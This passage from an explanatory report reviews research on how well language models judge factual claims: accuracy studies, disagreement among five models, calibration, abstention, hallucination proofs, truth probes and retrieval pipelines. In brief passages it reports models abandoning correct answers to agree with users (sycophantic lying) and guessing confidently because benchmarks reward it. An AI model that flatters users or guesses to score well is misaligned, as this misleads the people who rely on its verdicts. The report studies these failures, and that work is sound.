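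*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a larger collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was again the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% must refer only to the claims it judged, so GPT-4o judged about 42% of the whole collection correctly.

All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions (65% against 79% for GPT-4o). Saju and colleagues suggest that models rely partly on tone and plausibility, which may help them spot a dubious opinion but not a false statistic in neutral language. GPT-4o also did better on claims published after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%), even though it was less likely to have memorised the later verdicts.

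That explanation is plausible but unproven. The claims up to 2020 came from a different collection than the later ones, and the mix of true and false claims may have changed. If the newer claims were more often false, a model that tended to answer "false" would do better on them regardless of their tone. The same could be true of the opinions.

### More recent models and the Japanese test

Both multilingual studies used models that are now old. The Japanese test by Niwa and colleagues, from October 2026, includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, along with four smaller open models adapted to Japanese. When the models answered from memory, the open models' macro F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.49, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

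Scores rose to between 0.69 and 0.77 when the researchers supplied the exact passage the annotators had relied on. In a harder version, they supplied extracts from up to ten web pages and left the model to find the relevant ones. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 still scored about 0.70, but the weakest open model fell to 0.46, hardly better than its score from memory.

Even with the right passage, no model came close to a perfect score. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. Where a third annotator had overruled the other two, a model could lose marks for agreeing with those two.

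The open models also became far more likely to accept a claim when the researchers showed them the question and full chatbot answer it came from. One model, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of the claims Supported without this context and 93% with it, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. The two commercial models changed much less. Some models can evidently treat fluent surrounding text as evidence, which is a concern if someone pastes in a lawyer's whole argument and asks about one sentence.

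### Unsupported claims and false claims

Because the claims in the Japanese test came from chatbots' answers, the labels also indicate how often those chatbots were right. Annotators found support for 929 claims and refuted 250, so about one in five of the claims they could decide was wrong. They couldn't decide another 559 using the approved sources.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) studied such undecided claims on a larger scale. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with subjects that its own articles linked to. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 had subjects that Wikipedia covers. A program compared up to ten claims from each of these with the Wikipedia page. On average, the page supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and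 left 30.5% undecided.

The program found a contradiction for only about one claim in eighty, so the results don't show that the model got nearly a third of its claims wrong. The 97% accuracy figure is also misleading, because it leaves out the undecided claims, and nobody knows how many of those are true.

For example, a companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), checked ten claims from an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided. A wider set of approved websites supported five of those six.

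Undecided claims became more common as the subjects became more obscure. For subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush, Wikipedia supported 94% of the claims and left 4% undecided. For subjects six links away, it supported 56% and left 43% undecided. It never contradicted more than 2%. Many of the undecided claims may be true details that Wikipedia omits, or they may be plausible fabrications about people and places so obscure that no page contradicts them. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, and the companion paper warns that some articles may describe things that don't exist.

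The program that judged the claims ran on another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, so Saeed and Razniewski had a person check 99 of its verdicts against Wikipedia. The reviewer mostly agreed about which claims were supported or undecided, but found only 24 contradicted claims, compared with the program's 33. The real rate of contradiction may therefore be lower than 1.2%.

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with leading models' scores of over 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The contrast is a useful warning that exam scores cover only what the examiners thought to ask. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because exam answers are either right or wrong, with no equivalent of the undecided 30.5%.

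### Five models and 997 claims

Researchers can also study disputed claims by comparing models with each other. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* put 1,000 claims to five leading models (version 1.1 uses data from July 2026). Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, and the claims were the most recent suitable ones its users had submitted since the beginning of May. Lenz's software first reworded each claim to remove emotional and ambiguous language, and all five models received the same text.

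The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Each wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, chose a verdict from True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Fable 5 failed to return a usable answer for 145 claims, so the researchers substituted an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three claims still lacked a full set of verdicts, which left 997.

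| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None: all five agreed | 365 | 37% |
| One category, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two categories, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three categories, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| Four categories: True and False | 34 | 3% |

The study's headline finding is that the models disagreed on 63% of the claims. In most of those cases, the verdicts were only one category apart, and two careful people could accept the same facts and still differ over whether a claim is True or Mostly True. The better measure of real disagreement is the 23% of claims on which two verdicts were at least two categories apart.

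Lenz Research also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The measure gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. Alpha was 0.77, just below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require before relying on a set of ratings.

Some pairs of models agreed much more than others. Gemini and Grok chose the same verdict for 76% of the claims, but Gemini and Sonar did so for only 49%. Part of this gap comes from how the models use the scale. Gemini answered True or False for 83% of the claims, while Sonar did so for 43% and used the middle categories for the rest.

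Some of the claims that divided the models most seem to depend on definitions. For "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", Gemini answered True, GPT and Sonar answered False, and the other two answered Mostly True. The verdict probably depends on what "illegal" means, since a country can abolish slavery without making it a specific crime. Verdicts on "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed" also ranged from True to False, and the answer depends on how one defines a chicken egg. It is more worrying that the models split from True to False on whether the US Senate had approved a resolution to halt hostilities against Iran, since such votes are on public record. Even there, it may be arguable which stage of the process counts as approval.

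Lenz Research argues that the disagreement sets a minimum for the models' errors. Only one verdict can be the most accurate, so at least one model must be wrong whenever they differ. This argument is convincing when one model answers True and another False, but less so when they choose neighbouring categories, and Lenz Research acknowledges that some claims may reasonably fit more than one. It also cites AVeriTeC, an earlier collection of claims on which human annotators agreed only moderately well.

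The study has no correct answers to score against, so it can't establish which model was right or how often. All five models could also agree on the same mistake. Each model judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement between models may be variation that a single model would show if asked again. Another problem is that in 10 of the 5,000 runs, a model's web search sources included Lenz's own published verdict on the claim it was judging.

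Lenz also has an interest in the result, because it offers fact-checking and would benefit if people distrusted a single chatbot's answer. It has published the claims, verdicts and code, so others can check the counts.

Critics had objected to the labels in the first version, from May 2026. Models had to choose from True, Mostly True, Misleading and False, and "Misleading" fits awkwardly on that scale because an accurate statement can still mislead. Version 1.1 replaced it with Mixed and Mostly False, defined every label in the prompt, and had the models write their reasoning before choosing. This removed one likely cause of artificial disagreement. Lenz Research warns against comparing the two versions' numbers because the scale, models and claims all changed.

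The new version still gives models no way to abstain. Lenz Research explains that some models refused more readily than others in early tests, and that a refusal leaves the user without an answer. A model can instead indicate doubt through its confidence rating. Requiring a verdict is a reasonable way to compare judgements, but it must have forced some guesses. One claim stated that no lossless copy of an obscure music album exists anywhere, and the five models gave five different verdicts, most of them worse answers than "I can't tell" would have been.

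### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 75 are correct, its calibration error is 0.15.

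A model's confidence can help identify its wrong answers only if it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination, and a model can be well calibrated without it. For example, a model that judges 70% of claims correctly could report 70% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that number to pick out the wrong answers. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

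*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers. The researchers collected 347,496 answers from six openly available models to questions in law, medicine, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Some methods ask the model for its confidence, others analyse the text of its reasoning, and many use numbers the model computes internally as it works.

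The best method for discrimination had an average AUROC of 0.672, so it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about two times in three. A different method was best for calibration, with an average error of 0.148, roughly the same as in the example above. The models were fairly small and the questions weren't everyday claims, so leading chatbots may do better. But a person using a chatbot has fewer of these methods available than the researchers did, and often has only the confidence expressed in its reply.

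In the Lenz study, 76% of all answers came with a confidence of 9 or 10. Nobody can calculate calibration without correct answers to check against, but such high confidence is hard to reconcile with so much disagreement. The ratings also aren't comparable between models. Fable 5's average was 8.2 and Gemini's was 9.5. Gemini rated its confidence as 1 on 24 claims and almost always as 9 or 10 on the rest. It answered all 24 with a plain True or False, so it may have used the scale differently for those claims.

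The five ratings were more informative taken together. When every model reported 9 or 10, as happened on 451 claims, the verdicts differed by two or more categories only 3% of the time. When at least one model reported 6 or lower, they differed that much 54% of the time. A low rating from even one model was therefore a good sign that the models disagreed about the claim. Someone who consults a single chatbot doesn't have this information, and even when all five models agree, they can still be wrong.

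### Declining to give a verdict

A model that is unsure can also answer that the evidence is insufficient. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 models and 80 large databases on subjects such as schools, crime and sport. The databases have 4.6 million records on average, far too many for a model to read, so the models had to write search commands and work from the results.

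The data supported a third of the test claims, contradicted a third and could not settle the rest. Some of the undecidable claims concern information that the database lacks. One states that most families in the Californian town of Hyampom choose homeschooling, which the schools database does not cover. Others are opinions or speculation about what would have happened in different circumstances.

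GPT-5-mini did best, with 83% correct, but 17 of the 30 models scored below 55%. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely labelled a claim undecidable when the data could settle it, but they missed 22% and 32% of the undecidable claims respectively, usually by giving a definite verdict. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, correctly labelled 94% of the undecidable claims, but it used the label so freely that it was wrong more than half the time.

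GPT-4o often declined to judge the fact-checkers' claims, so commercial models do not always commit themselves too readily. Their caution seems to vary with the model, the instructions and the material. In court, a definite verdict on insufficient evidence is more dangerous than declining to judge, at least in a criminal trial, where gaps in the evidence should favour the defendant. Theologitis and colleagues tested mostly small and inexpensive models, and larger ones may be better at recognising when the evidence is insufficient.

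### Which everyday claims models handle well

Models are most dependable on plain facts that many people have written about and that seldom change, such as the danger of leaving a dog in a hot car and probably the typical lifespan of solar panels. It also helps if the claim has a clear yes-or-no answer. Of the 365 claims on which all five models in the Lenz study agreed, 95% were judged True or False. When a majority chose Mostly True, the other models agreed only 5% of the time.

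The subject of a claim is a less dependable guide. In the Lenz study, verdicts differed by at least two categories on 30% of health claims but only 13% of history claims. Yet Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had a low error rate on health claims, at 22%, compared with 37% for the economy and the environment. The two studies used different models, and the Lenz figures measure disagreement rather than error. Health claims also range from settled medical facts to disputed advice.

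Language and place have had a clearer effect on accuracy. GPT-3.5 misjudged 50% of claims in Serbian and 12.5% of those in Dutch. Qazi and colleagues found that five of their nine models were 6% to 12% less accurate on claims about poorer regions, such as Africa and South Asia, than on claims about richer ones. These gaps may have narrowed in newer models, but claims about small towns or minor companies are likely to remain difficult to judge because little has been published about them.

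Facts that change are risky when a model answers from memory. An electricity price or an ambulance charge may have been correct when the model's training data was collected and wrong by the time of the question. Search can help if it finds a current source, and the question should give the relevant date. In the Japanese test, stating the date noticeably changed some models' scores but had little effect on others.

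In the Japanese test, all six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the original question than on supplementary details, even when they were given the relevant web page. Sonnet 5 judged 67% of the direct answers correctly, compared with 77% of the details. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the six models, but a chatbot's overall accuracy may still overstate how well it handles the point a judge would care about most.

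Models do worst on particular facts that they have never encountered. When GPT-5-mini had no access to the databases, its accuracy on the claims in *CLAIMDB* fell from 83% to 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The temperature inside Niya Ross's car is even harder to judge, because no witness gave a figure for it.

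## What happens inside a model when it calls a statement true?

A language model produces the answer "true" the same way it produces any other word, by computing that it is likely to come next in the text. The answer is often correct. To find out why, researchers have used mathematical proofs, tests that change one word at a time, and measurements of the numbers inside the model.

### From the question to the verdict

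Suppose someone types "Solar panels usually last more than 20 years. True or false?" A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers for every token based on the tokens before it, so the list for the last token comes to reflect the whole question. The model uses that last list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "True" and "False".

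In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read these two probabilities directly, using a method called P(True). If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.60, "False" 0.20 and all other words the remaining 0.20, the method ignores the other words and calculates 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

A chatbot user normally sees only the chosen word. If the software always picks the more likely word, a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both print "True". If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, the first model will print "False" almost half the time. Someone who can see a probability such as 0.75 is seeing the probability of a word, which equals the chance that the statement is true only if the model is well calibrated.

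Many current models write out reasoning before the verdict. The mechanism is the same, but the verdict depends on the reasoning as well as the question, which can help a lot. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, reliably gets the correct answer, 1.

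### What training rewards

In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a penalty for each word it predicts. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

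That formula has no term for truth. The model does best by predicting what people wrote, so it favours true statements only to the extent that writers do. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday. Later training removes some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models copy from their training text.

### Why a model produces falsehoods even from true text

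Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that a model which has learned to match its training text will still produce some falsehoods, even when every sentence in that text is true. Their proof connects producing statements with telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. Call the valid ones V and the errors E, and write |V| and |E| for how many there are of each. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The result is:

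err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model produces is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of statements above the threshold in the model's output and their share in the training text.

Suppose, for example, that the training text should mention 100 people equally often. Each has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V| is 100 and |E| is 36,400. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20 people. Each date for those 20 people falls just below the threshold, so the model rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid statements, which is a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is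 0.10. The model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.20 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because its guesses for the 20 people are right once in 365 times.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. The model produces any error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more often than someone picking errors at random would. If valid statements fall below the threshold, a calibrated model must still assign their share of the probability to statements below it. The valid statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors receive the rest of that share.

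The theorem holds for any model that has finished pretraining, whatever its design. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but errors in the text would probably raise the rate further. The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect this after pretraining, because a large δ would mean that a simple adjustment could still lower the average penalty. The theorem does not make falsehoods inevitable in a finished chatbot. For example, a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never produce one, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

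The inequality is also not useful for a plain true-or-false question, which has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1. A separate theorem shows that the model's error rate on such questions must be at least that of the best classifier anyone could make from a model of the same design by choosing a probability threshold. If no such classifier can separate true from false on some subject, the model's verdicts on that subject will be unreliable too.

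### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model can't work one out from other facts. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

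A model may still memorise a fact it has seen only once. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many never appear at all. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, in which the share of a sample made up of things seen only once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in a text, it has probably left out many others.

The exact bound subtracts a few corrections:

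err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% means the error rate is at least about 18%, with a probability of at least 99%.

The date a company signed a contract is arbitrary in this sense, whereas the typical lifespan of solar panels follows from how they age.

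### Why models guess

After pretraining, companies train a model further to be useful and to avoid confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a company that trains for high scores will get a model that guesses.

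They propose stating a confidence target in each question. A question might include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% sure, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 9 points for a mistake. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9.

This argument about incentives does not show how many false answers the scoring causes. But it fits the finding that many models gave a definite verdict on a claim even when researchers gave them databases that could not settle it.

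### Unlikely events and impossible ones

A model that has learned how the world works should give an unusual event a higher probability than an impossible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 35 models that had only been pretrained. It compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences that differed by one word. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unusual, or from a brake, which is impossible.

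The models did well when the possible event was typical and the impossible word was unrelated to the subject, as with a postage stamp issuing the ticket. They did much worse when the possible event was unusual and the impossible word was related to the subject, as "brake" is to "car". In that condition, every model scored at or below chance on the 154 English pairs, and the models tested in Mandarin showed the same pattern. Larger models did no better, and no model in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose above chance on these pairs at any point in training.

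The models were evidently influenced by which words tend to occur together. The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something that only a person or animal can do. It also measures which sentence a model treats as more likely to appear in text, not how the model would answer a question. A current chatbot would very probably reply that a brake can't issue a parking ticket. The result still matters for courts because many trials concern an unusual event that one side says happened, and a model that relies on what is typical would be biased against that side.

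### What someone believes and what is true

Saying that someone knows something implies that it is true, while a belief can be false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models grasp this distinction, using 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, even when the statement is false.

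The fifteen models in that version confirmed 92.1% of the user's true beliefs but only 54.4% of the false ones. They confirmed 80.7% of false beliefs held by someone else. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, an expanded study that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, tested 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of true beliefs and 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones.

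Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the most recent of these models were over 90% reliable at the simpler task of telling true statements from false. When a user stated a false belief, the models lost marks because they did not acknowledge that the user held it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* gets this backwards, reporting that they failed to correct the belief.

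Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 family, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The table gives the average difference between the models' accuracy on true and false statements.

| How the user put it | Accuracy on true statements minus accuracy on false ones |
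|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that" | +50 points |
| "I am certain that" | +49 points |
| "I believe that" | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that" | −14 points |

The models' written reasoning suggests that they went wrong by checking whether the statement was true, which nobody had asked. They did this in 43% of a sample. When the statement was false, those answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to fact-check, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar phrases. An instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

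So the models could mostly separate a belief from a fact, but they answered the wrong question. That is a less serious fault than not being able to tell them apart, and users who know about it can largely correct it, but most users don't know. Someone who asks a chatbot what a witness believed may get an answer about what was true. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

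### Small changes to the text

In *Ross*, adding "beyond a reasonable doubt" to a question about a used car changed ChatGPT's answer. Haller and colleagues tested the effect of a statement's form more precisely by altering simple true and false statements without changing their meaning. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, put the words in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish.

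On the original statements, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time with the P(True) method. This figure fell steadily as the wording became less like ordinary text. On a harder set of exam questions, the decline was just as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly, so a correct answer to one wording does not guarantee a correct answer to another. Translation also reduced performance more than the text's lower familiarity would predict, though these were machine translations and may contain mistakes.

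The surrounding text also affects a model's answers and its confidence in them. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o school science questions with different kinds of supporting passage. Without a passage, it answered 73% correctly. When the passage gave the right answer but based it only on a guess or a vague memory, the model answered 88% correctly, with about the same confidence as without a passage. It used the answer in the passage but did not treat the weak reasoning as a warning. An irrelevant passage lowered its average confidence from 0.93 to 0.86, though it should have made no difference.

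### Looking for truth in the model's internal numbers

Researchers can also look for a verdict before the model produces any words. They train a small separate classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes in each layer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, began with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They fed each statement to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, in each of the model's 32 layers. For each layer, they used 1,116 of the statements to fit a probe of this form:

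probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average list, and w is a list of 4,096 weights that the training adjusts. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. σ then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction, called a "truth direction" because true statements should lie further along it than false ones. The researchers then tested the probe on the other 478 statements, and it was almost always right from the early layers onward.

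A probe can succeed without detecting truth, because it will rely on any feature that separates its training examples. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes of this kind in 2023. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail when "not" was added to a statement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that worked across subjects, which suggested that models represent truth more generally.

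*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the statements. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then judged statements about Spanish and English translations. The word-based classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the probes were right 97% of the time in both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, so wording can't explain their accuracy. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and judged "smaller than" statements, they were right 7% of the time in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The probe that scored 7% got nearly every statement backwards, probably because it had learned whether the larger number came first.

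Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal in layers 4 to 10 of the model. There, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" classified true statements as false, and false ones as true, whenever they contained "not". The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. The probes on the early layers had apparently picked up a mixture of truth and sentence form, which the model separates only in later layers.

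Other failures remained in the later layers. Probes trained on single facts did poorly on statements that require counting, such as a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the truth direction considerably. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better at counting.

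In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter model, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. On those lies they scored about 0.55, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. The model therefore has a direction common to these cases, but the researchers found it only by including examples of each. The combined probe might still fail on a new kind of falsehood.

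A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fed Google's Gemma 3 a script in which a chatbot gradually claims to be conscious. For questions about whether the model has conscious experiences, the activations placed "no" on the factual side at the start and "yes" there by the end. Basic science facts stayed where they were. The same reversal happened in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras. A court could not rely on a probe as a lie detector for chatbots if a long enough argument could change the reading on the point in dispute.

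### Asking whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted

A model's answer to a single true-or-false question doesn't show whether it has conflicting information or none. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, therefore asked the model separately whether it could verify the claim and whether it could refute it. They repeated each question and took the majority answer. The last column gives the results for three leading models of the time on 400 question-and-answer pairs from the SimpleQA trivia set.

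| Verified? | Refuted? | What it suggests | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The claim is true | 23% |
| No | Yes | The claim is false | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | The model's information conflicts | 31% |
| No | No | The model lacks the information | 11% |

The researchers treated the last two outcomes as abstentions. On the claims that remained, the models' macro F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.66 when they gave a single verdict on every claim. Across all the tests, the method raised macro F1 by 0.06 on average, left 46% of claims undecided, and took about twice as long. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two scores cover different claims. The single-verdict method might also have scored higher if it could have skipped the hardest claims.

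For 31% of the claims, the same model reported that it could both verify and refute them. The wording of each question probably led the model toward the answer it asked about, as happened when 3M's expert told ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault. Someone who asks only whether a claim can be verified would not see the contradiction.

The fourth outcome can also have more than one cause. When Allen and colleagues asked about the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, the model could neither verify nor refute it. The model had plenty of information, but the word "discovery" caused difficulty because people disagree about who discovered America. The method resembles hearing both sides of a case, but one model produces both arguments from the same memory, so neither argument can add new evidence.

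### Truth, or what people usually write?

One interpretation of these experiments is that models hold something like a representation of truth. The main evidence is that a probe trained on statements comparing numbers can also classify translations as true or false, even though the two kinds of statement share almost no wording. A model that had only memorised popular phrases would be unlikely to mark both kinds of true statement in the same way.

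The other reading is that models track what people usually write. This would account for the parking ticket from a brake, and for the decline when a familiar statement appears in an unfamiliar form. It also fits the results on fiction, where probes trained on facts about the world classify as true the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which is correct about the novel but never happened. The shared direction may therefore mark agreement with an established text, whether or not that text describes the real world.

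The two readings may be less opposed than they seem. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Shauli Ravfogel and others in which simple artificial models developed a truth direction merely because true statements tended to appear near other true statements. A model is better at predicting a text's next sentence if it can detect that the text is reliable. Learning what people write could therefore produce a real but imperfect signal of truth.

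It is less clear that models use the general signal when they answer. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along a direction specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

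## Does giving a model documents settle whether a claim is true?

Giving a model good documents usually makes its verdicts more accurate. But a document can show only what somebody wrote, and a person still has to ask whether the writer was right and whether the text applies to the facts in dispute. One large study of political claims reported dramatic gains from retrieval, but the documents contained the verdicts the models were supposed to reach.

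### The retrieval pipeline

A retrieval system turns the claim into a query, searches a collection of documents, ranks the results, and inserts the top-ranked passages into the model's input, and the model then answers. An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong verdict.

The simplest way to look for documents is to search for the claim itself. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, show how this can fail with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so the search may miss it. Some systems have the model write follow-up questions, such as which country Alder is in, but a poor question won't find the passage either.

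The search program then compares the query with the passages in its collection. One common method, BM25, ranks passages higher when they contain the same words as the query. Another, dense retrieval, converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers and finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's, so it can match text with different wording. Hybrid search combines the two. In the version Pavlíček and colleagues used, a passage scores 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) in each method's list, and the program adds the two scores. A passage that both methods rank fairly high can therefore outrank one that only one method ranks first.

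No search method can find a page missing from the collection, and the best method depends on the material. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared the winner of a 2025 fact-checking competition with a simple word-matching program. On claims about biomedical research, the winner's first five results included 73% of the relevant documents, compared with 22% for word matching. On claims about politics and everyday matters from the open web, the winner found 7% and word matching found 13%.

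Ranking matters because the model reads only the top-ranked passages. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested ranking on 166 scientific claims. The best method put a relevant sentence first for 56% of the claims and in the top five for 94%. The search was easy because the program was told which research abstract to look in. Such programs measure how closely a passage matches the claim, not whether the passage is accurate, so a page that repeats a false claim word for word may rank very high.

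Next, the program inserts the chosen passages into the model's input, which has limited space. Pavlíček and colleagues allowed at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. If a follow-up search finds something new, the program chooses again, and the new passage may replace one that was needed to judge the claim. The input also leaves out the rest of the page each passage came from, which may have contained a date, a condition or a correction.

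Finally, the model's answer may not match the text it was given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking of how faithfully models summarise a supplied document. The latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, where a hallucination is a statement that the document doesn't support.

Several of these problems can occur together. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the right sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The model wrote that the sentence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A checking program found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

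### Failing to find the evidence and failing to use it

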